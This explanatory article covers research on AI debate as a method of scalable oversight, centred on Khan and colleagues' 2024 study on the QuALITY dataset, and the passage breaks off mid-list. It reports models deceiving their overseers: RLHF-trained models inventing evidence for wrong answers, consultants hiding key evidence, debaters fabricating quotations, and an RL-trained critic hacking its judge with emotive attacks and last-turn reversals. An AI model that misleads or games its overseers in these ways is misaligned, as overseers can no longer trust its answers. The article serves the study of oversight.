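# Akbir Khan and the 2024 study of AI debate, persuasion and truthful answers

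## The problem of judging answers from a more expert model

Akbir Khan is a machine-learning researcher who studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. While a doctoral student at University College London, Khan led the project behind *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), written with John Hughes, Dan Valentine and seven others. The paper won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Khan later became a member of technical staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to the profile *Akbir Khan* by MATS, a research programme that funded two of the co-authors. The 2024 experiments tested whether a judge who lacks the information needed to answer a question can still find the right answer by reading a debate between two large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots)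 that have that information.

The question matters because of how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a chatbot's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with the reward model. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, a wrong answer that looks right earns the same score as a right one, so training rewards the chatbot for making its answers look right.

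In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues, including Khan, measured how RLHF affects people's ability to spot a model's wrong answers. They trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and defend its answers, then gave 35 hired readers three minutes per question to check the results. After RLHF, the readers approved 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the reward model, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one of the reward models. The trained model had become better at picking, and sometimes inventing, evidence for wrong answers. In a similar test on computer programs, false approvals rose by 18.3 percentage points. Readers given more time would have caught more of the errors, but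 extra time is little help to a rater who lacks the expertise to check the work at all.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) add that oversight methods should keep working after models reach roughly human-level performance, which makes the methods hard to test in advance. They used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts mark the results only at the end. In a first trial, people who could chat with an unreliable assistant scored about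 10 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The assistant made mistakes, but nobody had told it to mislead anyone.

### The 2018 debate proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei considered a harder case, in which the supervisor cannot trust anything the model says. Working at OpenAI, they proposed having a second, equally capable model argue against the first.

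1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to raise its own chance of winning.

The debate itself serves as training. Afterwards a user needs only the answer from the second step.

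Debate depends on the assumption that, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, an agent that lies will tend to lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and honesty becomes the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues made clear that experiments must determine whether the assumption holds in a given setting.

The theoretical case for debate explains why a short debate might be enough to settle a very large question. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a million, and the judge cannot recount them. Bob thinks her figure is wrong. Alice must then give a separate count for each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check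 whether that number is prime. The full justification for the answer is an enormous tree of claims, but the debate follows only one path through it, and Bob has a strong incentive to choose the path that leads to the error.

Complexity theory classifies problems by the computation they need. Suppose the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, the judge can solve the problems in the class P by computing H(q). If one agent may offer a solution x, the judge can settle whether any x makes H(q, x) true. These problems form the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. If an opponent may reply with y, the judge can settle whether some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y. Each further turn adds another "some" or "every" condition, and when the number of turns can grow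 with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.

Perfect play is a demanding requirement. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original framework assumed an honest debater able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and they designed new protocols that need only a polynomial number. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), an OpenAI post accompanying the original framework, Amodei and Irving conceded that people might judge badly even after the agents had narrowed the debate to the simplest disputed facts, or might believe whatever they wanted to.

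### Hiding the text from the judge

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough to test the idea, so Irving and colleagues used images instead. They also had no debaters smarter than the judge, so they gave the debaters more information than the judge. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true label while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, six in all, to an image classifier that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time, while in the debates the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because both sides had committed to a label in advance and the classifier only had to choose between two digits instead of ten. With all ten labels open, the honest side won on 74.4% of the images, still a clear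 improvement over random pixels.

The hidden-text setting applies the same method to language by letting the debaters read a source text that the judge cannot see. Most of the experiments use QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of around 5,000 words, with each question reduced to the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Julian Michael, who worked on debate at New York University, explained that repeatable sandwiching tests are hard to find, and that this setup provides one because a person who has read the story can play the expert and a person who hasn't can play the non-expert. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can measure judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge ends up answering correctly.

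In an invented example, two debaters argue about why a lighthouse keeper named Marta leaves the lamp dark on the last night of a story. One has to argue that she ran out of oil, the other that she wanted the supply ship to miss the island. The first quotes a line in which Marta kicks the oil can and it rings hollow. The second replies that she had more oil, quoting a line in which she rolls a full drum into the cellar and locks the door. The first says the drum held drinking water. The second then quotes a line about the smell of paraffin on the cellar stairs. A judge who has never seen the story can now be fairly sure that the oil had not run out. All the quotations were genuine, but the one about the hollow can was misleading because it left out the full drum.

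In the 2018 scheme, the judge would rule only on what was in the drum, and that ruling would decide the whole debate. A debater who dropped the drum for a new argument would lose. In the later experiments, the judge mostly reads the entire transcript and weighs everything in it, including anything said about Marta's quarrel with the ship's captain. Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic explained this choice in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Without a formal tree of claims, the process should be less brittle, but some questions take enormous resources to settle and others may be impossible. Having the judge read everything also weakens the link with the theory, since the twenty-round prime count works only because the judge never has to look at the rest of the tree. The experiments also usually assign the answers, so one debater must defend the wrong one, whereas the agents in the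 2018 game were free to agree.

A judge who knows nothing about Marta can only guess between the two answers. Almost any information from the story will help, so beating that guess would be little evidence for debate in particular. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tougher comparison called consultancy. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half of the time, and the judge questions the expert and then accepts or rejects the answer. The consultant gets twice each debater's word allowance, so the judge receives as much text per round as in a debate, but there is no opponent. If Marta's judge gets the consultant who argues for the empty can, nobody will mention the cellar unless the judge thinks to ask.

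Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person rates the output of one model that may or may not be honest. A model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time, and nobody instructs it to lie the rest of the time. So if debate outperforms consultancy, that shows the value of an opponent when the expert is as likely to be wrong as right, but it doesn't directly show that debate is better than ordinary RLHF.

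Hiding the text from the judge imitates only one kind of expertise. Irving said in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the debaters in such tests have more knowledge than the judge, but that in tasks that call for reasoning, or for wiring a house, their advantage may be something other than knowledge. A visible-evidence setting, in which the judge sees the same problem and evidence as the debaters but is less capable, comes closer to this second kind of advantage.

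### Experiments before 2024

The first tests on QuALITY found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three short extracts from the story attached. Online workers then had 90 seconds to consult the story and choose an answer. They were more accurate when they also saw the extracts than when they had only the story. Adding the arguments brought no further gain, and accuracy was highest without them.

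Those writers had worked independently, so they hadn't rebutted each other's arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments, picked better judges and gave them up to five minutes. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, judges who saw only the story and the extracts chose correctly 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for judges who also read both rounds of argument. The difference was not statistically significant. In both studies the judges could search the story for themselves, which narrowed the gap in knowledge that debate was supposed to overcome.

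Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, to debate QuALITY questions in front of judges who could not read the story and saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. Judges could question the debaters and end the session when they chose, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. Judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% with consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a later paper led by Samuel Arnesen, reports that Michael and colleagues attributed the contrast with the 2022 results to longer debates, a fully hidden story and the judge's freedom to ask questions. The 10-point gap is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the conditions were not perfectly matched, since the team added consultancy months after the debates had begun.

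When GPT-4 replaced the students, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which was not a significant difference. One likely reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. As a consultant arguing for one, it fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants, so an opponent could add little. Judges did worse, at 74% accuracy, when it argued for the right answer. GPT-4 was also a poor opponent in debates, where it repeated quotations it had already used and engaged weakly with the other side.

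Michael and colleagues found it hopeful that debate was more accurate, and consultancy less accurate, with skilled humans than with GPT-4, since this is the pattern one would want if models keep getting better at arguing. The judges' errors fit this pattern. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which should happen less often with more skilled debaters. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which should happen more often with more skilled consultants. But the trend rested on two kinds of debater, a language model and a group of students, who differ in many ways besides skill.

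Radhakrishnan's experiments at Anthropic varied the debaters' skill more directly, by training it. Versions of Claude 2 each wrote a single opening argument without seeing the other side's, because earlier attempts at several rounds had produced models that failed to engage with their opponents. Reinforcement learning rewarded each argument according to how strongly the judge, also a model, favoured its answer. The debaters became more persuasive, and judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, against about 67% for a judge that saw no arguments. But Radhakrishnan was training the judge on correct answers at the same time, and each of those figures averages over debaters of every strength, so the judge's training probably accounts for the rise. Accuracy showed no strong trend as debater strength increased. Radhakrishnan thought this more likely to reflect the limits of the models of the day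 than a flaw in debate.

Radhakrishnan thanked Khan for feedback on that work and became a co-author of the 2024 paper. By then, debate had beaten consultancy only when people did the arguing, and the evidence on more skilled debaters conflicted. Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether debate between language models could also beat consultancy, and whether a judge who saw only the transcript would find the truth more or less often as the models became more persuasive.

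## The 2024 experiments with model judges and human judges

Khan and colleagues kept the hidden-text setting and used language models as the debaters. They took their questions from the hard part of QuALITY. The questions were about science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which the human judges were unlikely to have read. They used a question only if every reader with unlimited time answered it correctly and found it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds answered it correctly.

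A debate lasted three rounds. In each round both debaters wrote at the same time and saw only the earlier rounds, so neither could reply to the other's final argument. Each debater was told to present a case, then attack the opponent's case, then answer the opponent's attack. Both sides got the same instructions except for the answer to defend, because models that knew their answer was wrong tended to concede. Debaters could write up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, which limited every transcript to 900 words.

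The debaters could quote from the story. A simple program compared each quotation with the text, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked exact matches as verified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. The program checked only the wording, so the misleading line about Marta's hollow oil can would have passed.

Model judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position in the transcript. To cancel this out, the team had each model judge read every debate twice, with the order of the two sides swapped the second time, and averaged the results.

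The debaters were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral. Newer models have superseded all of them. Anthropic retired Claude 1.3 in November 2024 and Claude 2.1 in July 2025, according to its *Model deprecations* page. The version of GPT-4-Turbo in the study went offline in March 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum.

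### Making debaters more persuasive

To get debaters of different strengths, Khan and colleagues mostly left the models as they were and changed how they produced each argument. Their main method was best-of-N sampling, which means generating N candidate arguments and keeping the one that a scoring model rates highest. With N set to 16, it worked like this:

1. The debater writes sixteen versions of its argument for the round.
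2. The program checks the quotations in each version.
3. GPT-4-Turbo, which cannot see the story, reads each version next to a stock reply in which the opponent merely insists on being right.
4. GPT-4-Turbo has to name the correct answer, A or B. The version that makes it give the debater's letter the highest probability goes into the debate.

The scoring model therefore imitates the judge. It has no answer key, so it can score a true argument above a false one only by rating it more convincing.

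The other method was critique-and-refinement. A critic model that could read the story wrote several critiques of a debater's draft, a scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the draft. This was more persuasive than a single unrevised draft but less persuasive than best-of-N sampling. Khan and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to write a useful critique than to recognise a good argument. Debaters also conceded more often when given critiques, because those defending the wrong answer sometimes received criticism they could not address.

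### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

The basic measure is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers the second time. A debater's persuasiveness is its average win rate with both sets of answers. If a debater wins 80% of the time with one set and 40% with the other, it averages 60%, so it is more persuasive than its opponent, which averages 40%.

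Developers can calculate a debater's persuasiveness from the judge's votes alone, so they could select or train debaters for it without knowing which answers are correct. To test whether doing so also makes the judge more accurate, they need questions with known answers, like these.

Judge accuracy would also be a poor target for improving the debaters. A model that gave up whenever it had to defend a wrong answer would lead judges to perfect accuracy on a test with known answers, but would be useless on a question where neither the model nor the judge knew the answer.

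Running every possible match among 20 debaters would have been expensive, so Khan and colleagues used Elo, a chess rating system that turns the results of some matches into a rating for every player. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Equal ratings predict an even split, and every 400 points of lead multiplies the predicted odds of winning by ten. The team chose the ratings that best predicted the win rates it observed.

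They also gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. When two copies of the same model debate, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins. The predicted judge accuracy is therefore:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((incorrect rating − correct rating) / 400))

If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and accuracy is 50%. If the correct rating is 200 points higher, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32 and accuracy is 1/1.32, or 76%. A gap of about 346 points gives 88% accuracy.

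The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between a debater's rating when arguing for the correct answer and its rating when arguing for an incorrect one. A debater that gained 100 points on both ratings would be more persuasive, but the judge would be no more accurate. The formula doesn't guarantee that more persuasive debaters help the judge, so Khan and colleagues had to test this by experiment.

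### Results with model judges

The most persuasive set-up used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling. The table compares the accuracy of model judges with that of the human judges described below.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | Not tested |

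Without help, the model judge did no better than chance, which suggests that it had not memorised the stories. Debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between that baseline and a judge with the full story, while consultancy closed about an eighth. Debate also beat consultancy on a set of 400 questions with every model judge Khan and colleagues tried, and stronger judges gained more from debate.

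The tournament tested the claim in the paper's title, that debating with more persuasive models leads to more truthful answers. Its 20 debaters were built from four models with different amounts of best-of-N sampling and critique. Each played four others over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 different questions, and judge accuracy rose strongly with the debater's rating.

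The same trend appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates, even though the scoring model had selected arguments likely to persuade GPT-4-Turbo. So the more persuasive debaters were not just exploiting weaknesses particular to one judge. But the trend was weaker when a different scoring model, the base version of GPT-4, selected arguments for the GPT-4-Turbo judge.

The twenty debaters came from only four models, and the choice of model affected persuasiveness more than anything else. Part of the trend may therefore arise because more capable models debate better in general. This can't explain all of it, because accuracy also rose when the model stayed the same and only N, the number of candidate arguments, increased. For GPT-4-Turbo, though, persuasiveness levelled off after 16 candidates. Best-of-N sampling also only picks from arguments that the model would already write.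 Khan and colleagues described the result as "weak evidence" that debate produces truthful information when both sides play optimally.

### Quotations and biased judges

The stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while the weaker debaters made up quotations more often. Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running debates and consultancies with only arguments, with only quotations, and with both. The judge was most accurate with only quotations, less accurate with both, and least accurate with only arguments, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily without quotations.

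In the 2022 studies, adding arguments to the extracts did not help either. Much of the benefit of debate on these questions seems to come from two opponents searching the story for evidence. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in the main experiments because that format was more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

Model judges also needed a lot of correction before they were usable. They preferred longer arguments, even when these were worse, so the team strictly enforced the word limits. They were overconfident, and sometimes stayed more than 98% confident while reversing a verdict after the answers swapped places. The first judges also believed invented quotations as readily as real ones. The team rewrote the judge's instructions and tested the new version by altering the verification marks in finished debates. Accuracy fell when the correct side's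 quotations lost their verified status and stayed high when the incorrect side's did, as it should.

GPT-4-Turbo judged about as well after one or two rounds of debate as after three or more, and weaker judges got worse with extra rounds. Taking the majority verdict of several judgements raised accuracy in debates by about 4 percentage points.

### Why more persuasive consultants lowered accuracy

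In consultancy the trend ran the other way. As consultants became more persuasive, judge accuracy fell.

Suppose the judge accepts a correct consultant with probability c_c and an incorrect one with probability c_i. The judge is right to accept the correct half of the consultants and to reject the rest, so:

accuracy = (c_c + 1 − c_i) / 2

The consultant's persuasiveness is the average of c_c and c_i. If, for example, the judge accepts 90% of correct consultants and 80% of incorrect ones, persuasiveness is 85% and accuracy is (0.90 + 1 − 0.80) / 2, or 55%. If better arguments raise the two acceptance rates to 92% and 90%, persuasiveness rises to 91% but accuracy falls to 51%. If the judge accepted everything, persuasiveness would be 100% and accuracy 50%.

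Khan and colleagues found that more sampling helped consultants arguing for incorrect answers more than those arguing for correct ones. They suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending incorrect ones, which left more room to improve at defending incorrect answers. Choosing among many candidate responses also gives a consultant more chances to find a deceptive approach that works.

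A debate judge who accepts one debater's answer must reject the other's. When both debaters become more persuasive, the judge's accuracy depends on which of them improves more, and on these questions the debater arguing for the correct answer improved more.

### The human trial

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, an annotation company, and paid them $35 an hour. After a week of training on easier questions, the team kept 21, choosing those who tended to agree with the others and explained their verdicts well. The team did not select them by accuracy on the hard questions, because a real overseer would have no answer key. In the final test the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, and nobody told them whether they were right.

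Half of the set-ups were static, so the judge read a finished transcript. For static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant in the judge's place. In the interactive set-ups, the human judge could comment or ask questions after each round. Debate beat consultancy in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) set-ups, although the second p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The seven smaller experiments that led up to the test add some support, because debate beat consultancy in every one that compared the two.

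The 60% baseline for people without help is less secure, because it comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions. The team did not test people who had the full story. The QuALITY paper had reported 89% accuracy for such readers on hard questions, and Khan and colleagues expected them to do better on their own selection of questions.

Letting judges ask questions made no difference to accuracy in debates. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. The finding also counts against one explanation for the disappointing results of 2022, which is that those judges could not question the debaters.

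Human judges' stated confidence also matched their accuracy more closely in debates than in consultancies. If anything they were too cautious, whereas the model judges were overconfident. Excluding static-debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Combining up to six judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%.

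To test whether people also judge more accurately when the debaters are more persuasive, the team ran another experiment with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 sampling (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). The GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main test was rated 141. People were less accurate with both weaker debaters, which fits the trend, but they did about equally well with the two, even though the ratings differed by 139 points. Those ratings came from model judges, and people may find different things persuasive. The evidence that the trend holds for human judges is much weaker than the evidence for model judges, because it covers only three debaters and each experiment used different questions.

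### Where the human judges went wrong

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts and recorded one or more causes for each. In 67% of cases, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. In 26% it had not properly answered its opponent, and in 25% the judge had misread something or missed key evidence.

One of these debates was about why a character called Paul was in Tangier. In the story, two aliens disguised as humans tell each other their business on Earth. Paul is looking for a source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The correct debater quoted the line about meat, the other debater quoted the line about tourists, and each said that Paul had spoken the line it quoted. Both quotations were genuine, but neither showed who was speaking. In the story's next line, Paul frowns and complains that the tourists'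 wars could spoil a lot of good meat. Quoting that line would probably have settled the question, but the correct debater used the same quotation in all three rounds. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

The most common problem in consultancies, present in 74% of the mistaken verdicts, was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. A judge who gets no contrary evidence can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. In one case the consultant argued that a stranger in a small town was using a false name, when he was really a visitor from another star. The judge suspected this and asked about it twice, but the consultant kept pointing out that nobody in town knew the name and never mentioned a passage about centuries of travel between stars.

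Michael and colleagues had found the same two main causes of error in their experiments with human debaters. In 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, so these debates would remain hard to judge even with better debaters.

### Limits stated in the paper

Khan and colleagues cautioned that future models may reason better than their supervisors as well as have access to more information, and debate had not helped in the team's earlier trials without a hidden text. The debaters had also been trained with RLHF, which tends to make models honest, so it is unclear how well debate would work with models that try to deceive.

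The results also depend on verified evidence. Without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent another version of the story, and the judge could not detect it. Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to need their own ways of checking claims, such as experimental data in physics. A scientific question may depend on a whole literature, which is much harder to search and quote than one short story. A stronger model may also use information from its training that it cannot trace to a source, and a quotation tool could not verify that information.

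## Objections on the Alignment Forum and the experiments that tested them

Khan and colleagues presented their results in February 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research that shares many posts with LessWrong. Commenters doubted that the results would hold for questions that weren't about short stories, for debaters trained to win, or for models that lie well. Later experiments give evidence on all three doubts, some more directly than others.

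### The abstract and the title

Ryan Greenblatt liked the paper but thought its abstract overstated the findings. The team had written that debate "consistently helps" models and people answer questions. Greenblatt wanted that sentence limited to QuALITY and to debaters who know more than otherwise similar judges. A co-author who posts as Dan Molloy agreed to add caveats. Khan and colleagues begin the sentence with "On the QuALITY comprehension task" in the version in the conference proceedings.

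Another commenter objected that people working on AI governance might read only the paper's title and conclude that persuasive models lead to truthful answers in general. Replacing "leads" with "led" would have been enough, but the title did not change. Someone replied that titles have to be short and often make a conceptual point for which the paper is only weak evidence, so caveats fit better in the abstract. The critic answered that a title can name the aim of a line of research without stating a result. That seems right, since the paper tested its central trend on a single dataset.

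### When the judge sees the same evidence

Greenblatt's main concern, which the paper also acknowledged, was that future supervisors may lack ability as well as information. Greenblatt also believed that debate had failed on other datasets. If so, the paper showed only that the team had found one task where debate works. A more natural test would give physics questions to a much weaker judge and compare debate with letting that judge solve the problems alone.

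Debate had failed in the team's early trials. On datasets of exam questions or algebra problems, a debater assigned the wrong answer often couldn't argue for it convincingly. It would concede or point out the error it had just put in its own working, even after the team rewrote the instructions. Judges weaker than GPT-4 gained little or nothing from debates. Molloy explained that when GPT-4 was both debater and judge, the transcript mostly added noise on questions GPT-4 could already answer, and on harder questions the debaters had no valid arguments. Molloy did not consider these failures strong evidence, because the team had spent only a few weeks on the trials and had not trained any debaters.

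Molloy then proposed a test to run once GPT-5 existed. GPT-5 would debate before a GPT-4 judge that had the same evidence, on tasks where GPT-5 does far better than GPT-4 does unaided. If the debates did not make GPT-4 more accurate than it was alone, Molloy said, "that would be an update against debate for me".

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), led by Zachary Kenton, tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks than in the hidden-text experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes that debate also did not consistently beat judges who answered directly. Molloy had this comparison in mind,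 but the experiments came before GPT-5, so the debaters were much weaker than the test required.

Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The weaker judge received the problem, the solution and the exchange, and decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a form of consultancy in which the model defended its solution without a critic.

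They measured the judge by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for its two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it) and recall (the share of solutions deserving the verdict that receive it). If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has 60% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 37.5%, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

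| Debaters / judge | Task | Problems solved alone, debater / judge | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler judge instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
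| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

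These experiments have the gap in ability that Molloy asked for, especially on the logic puzzles, and the judge sees the same evidence. But the judge grades a proposed solution rather than finding its own, and the main comparison is with consultancy. The critic is also free to agree with the solution. In a comment on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the same work, a reader named Julian objected that the setup was "just" a scaffolded grader and not adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues replied that they had deliberately tested a collaborative version. Their results are good evidence that a stronger model's criticism can help a weaker judge, but they don't show what happens when the critic must oppose a correct solution.

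Carro and colleagues did assign opposing claims. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The study had 507 human participants across five conditions, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Among those who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the judges ended only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The questions were also largely factual, so the debaters' main advantage over these judges was probably knowledge again.

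Of the model judges in the same study, GPT-4o, a later relative of GPT-4, is the closest match to Molloy's test. It chose correctly 86.4% of the time on its own and 84.8% after reading the debates, not a significant change. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The GPT-4o result counts somewhat against debate, but its accuracy was already high enough to leave little room for improvement. Molloy's test remains undecided because it required debaters that were much better than the judge on the questions being debated. Carro and colleagues chose debaters by their rank on general leaderboards and did not measure that gap.

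### From selecting arguments to training debaters

A commenter was surprised that the team had made debaters "more persuasive" by selecting their arguments with best-of-N sampling rather than by training the models to persuade the judge. Khan didn't think this mattered much, and called best-of-N "a really good approximation of what happens under RL-finetuning" (further training by reinforcement learning). Molloy was more cautious and thought it was a reasonable approximation of moderate amounts of training.

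The difference matters because training may encourage judge hacking, which means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors instead of having the better case. Selection can also produce some of this behaviour. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that models that learn to fool a judge that has no reference answer show the same pattern under best-of-N sampling alone, in both code and competition mathematics. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) increased the number of candidate solutions from one to 20 on ten programming questions. When they selected solutions only for the judge's approval, the judge approved more of them but fewer were correct, and adding a critic removed this problem.

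However, training can change a model's behaviour more than selection can. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) explain in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* that reinforcement learning adjusts the model step by step, so the trained model can behave in ways the original almost never would.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had already reported in 2024 that training debaters on QuALITY made the judge more accurate, which Radhakrishnan's earlier training had not clearly done. Wells and colleagues used competition mathematics instead and hid nothing from the judge. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and a much smaller model decided whether to accept it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the proposer when the judge accepted the solution and the critic when the judge rejected it.

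The proposer's solutions became more accurate. With the weaker judge, they improved more than under consultancy but less than when training used the true answers. Meanwhile the judge got worse, increasingly rejecting correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotive language. In the longer version of the game, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct and then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

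In 2024, Molloy predicted that human debaters who knew their judge was a language model would try strange strategies, and that persuasiveness might then stop tracking accuracy. In this experiment, reinforcement learning found such strategies without human help. The proposer still improved, perhaps because the judge remained more likely to accept a better solution even when it rejected most solutions. Judge accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers can therefore move in opposite directions, and the 2024 study measured only judge accuracy. Wells and colleagues treat their result as preliminary because each curve comes from one random seed and they spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy.

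Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a similar game at Google DeepMind with stronger models and harder problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model takes the place of the human rater. Each step of their training worked as follows:

1. Alice, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves a mathematics problem.
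2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides eight times whether Alice's answer is correct.
4. Alice's basic reward is the share of those votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

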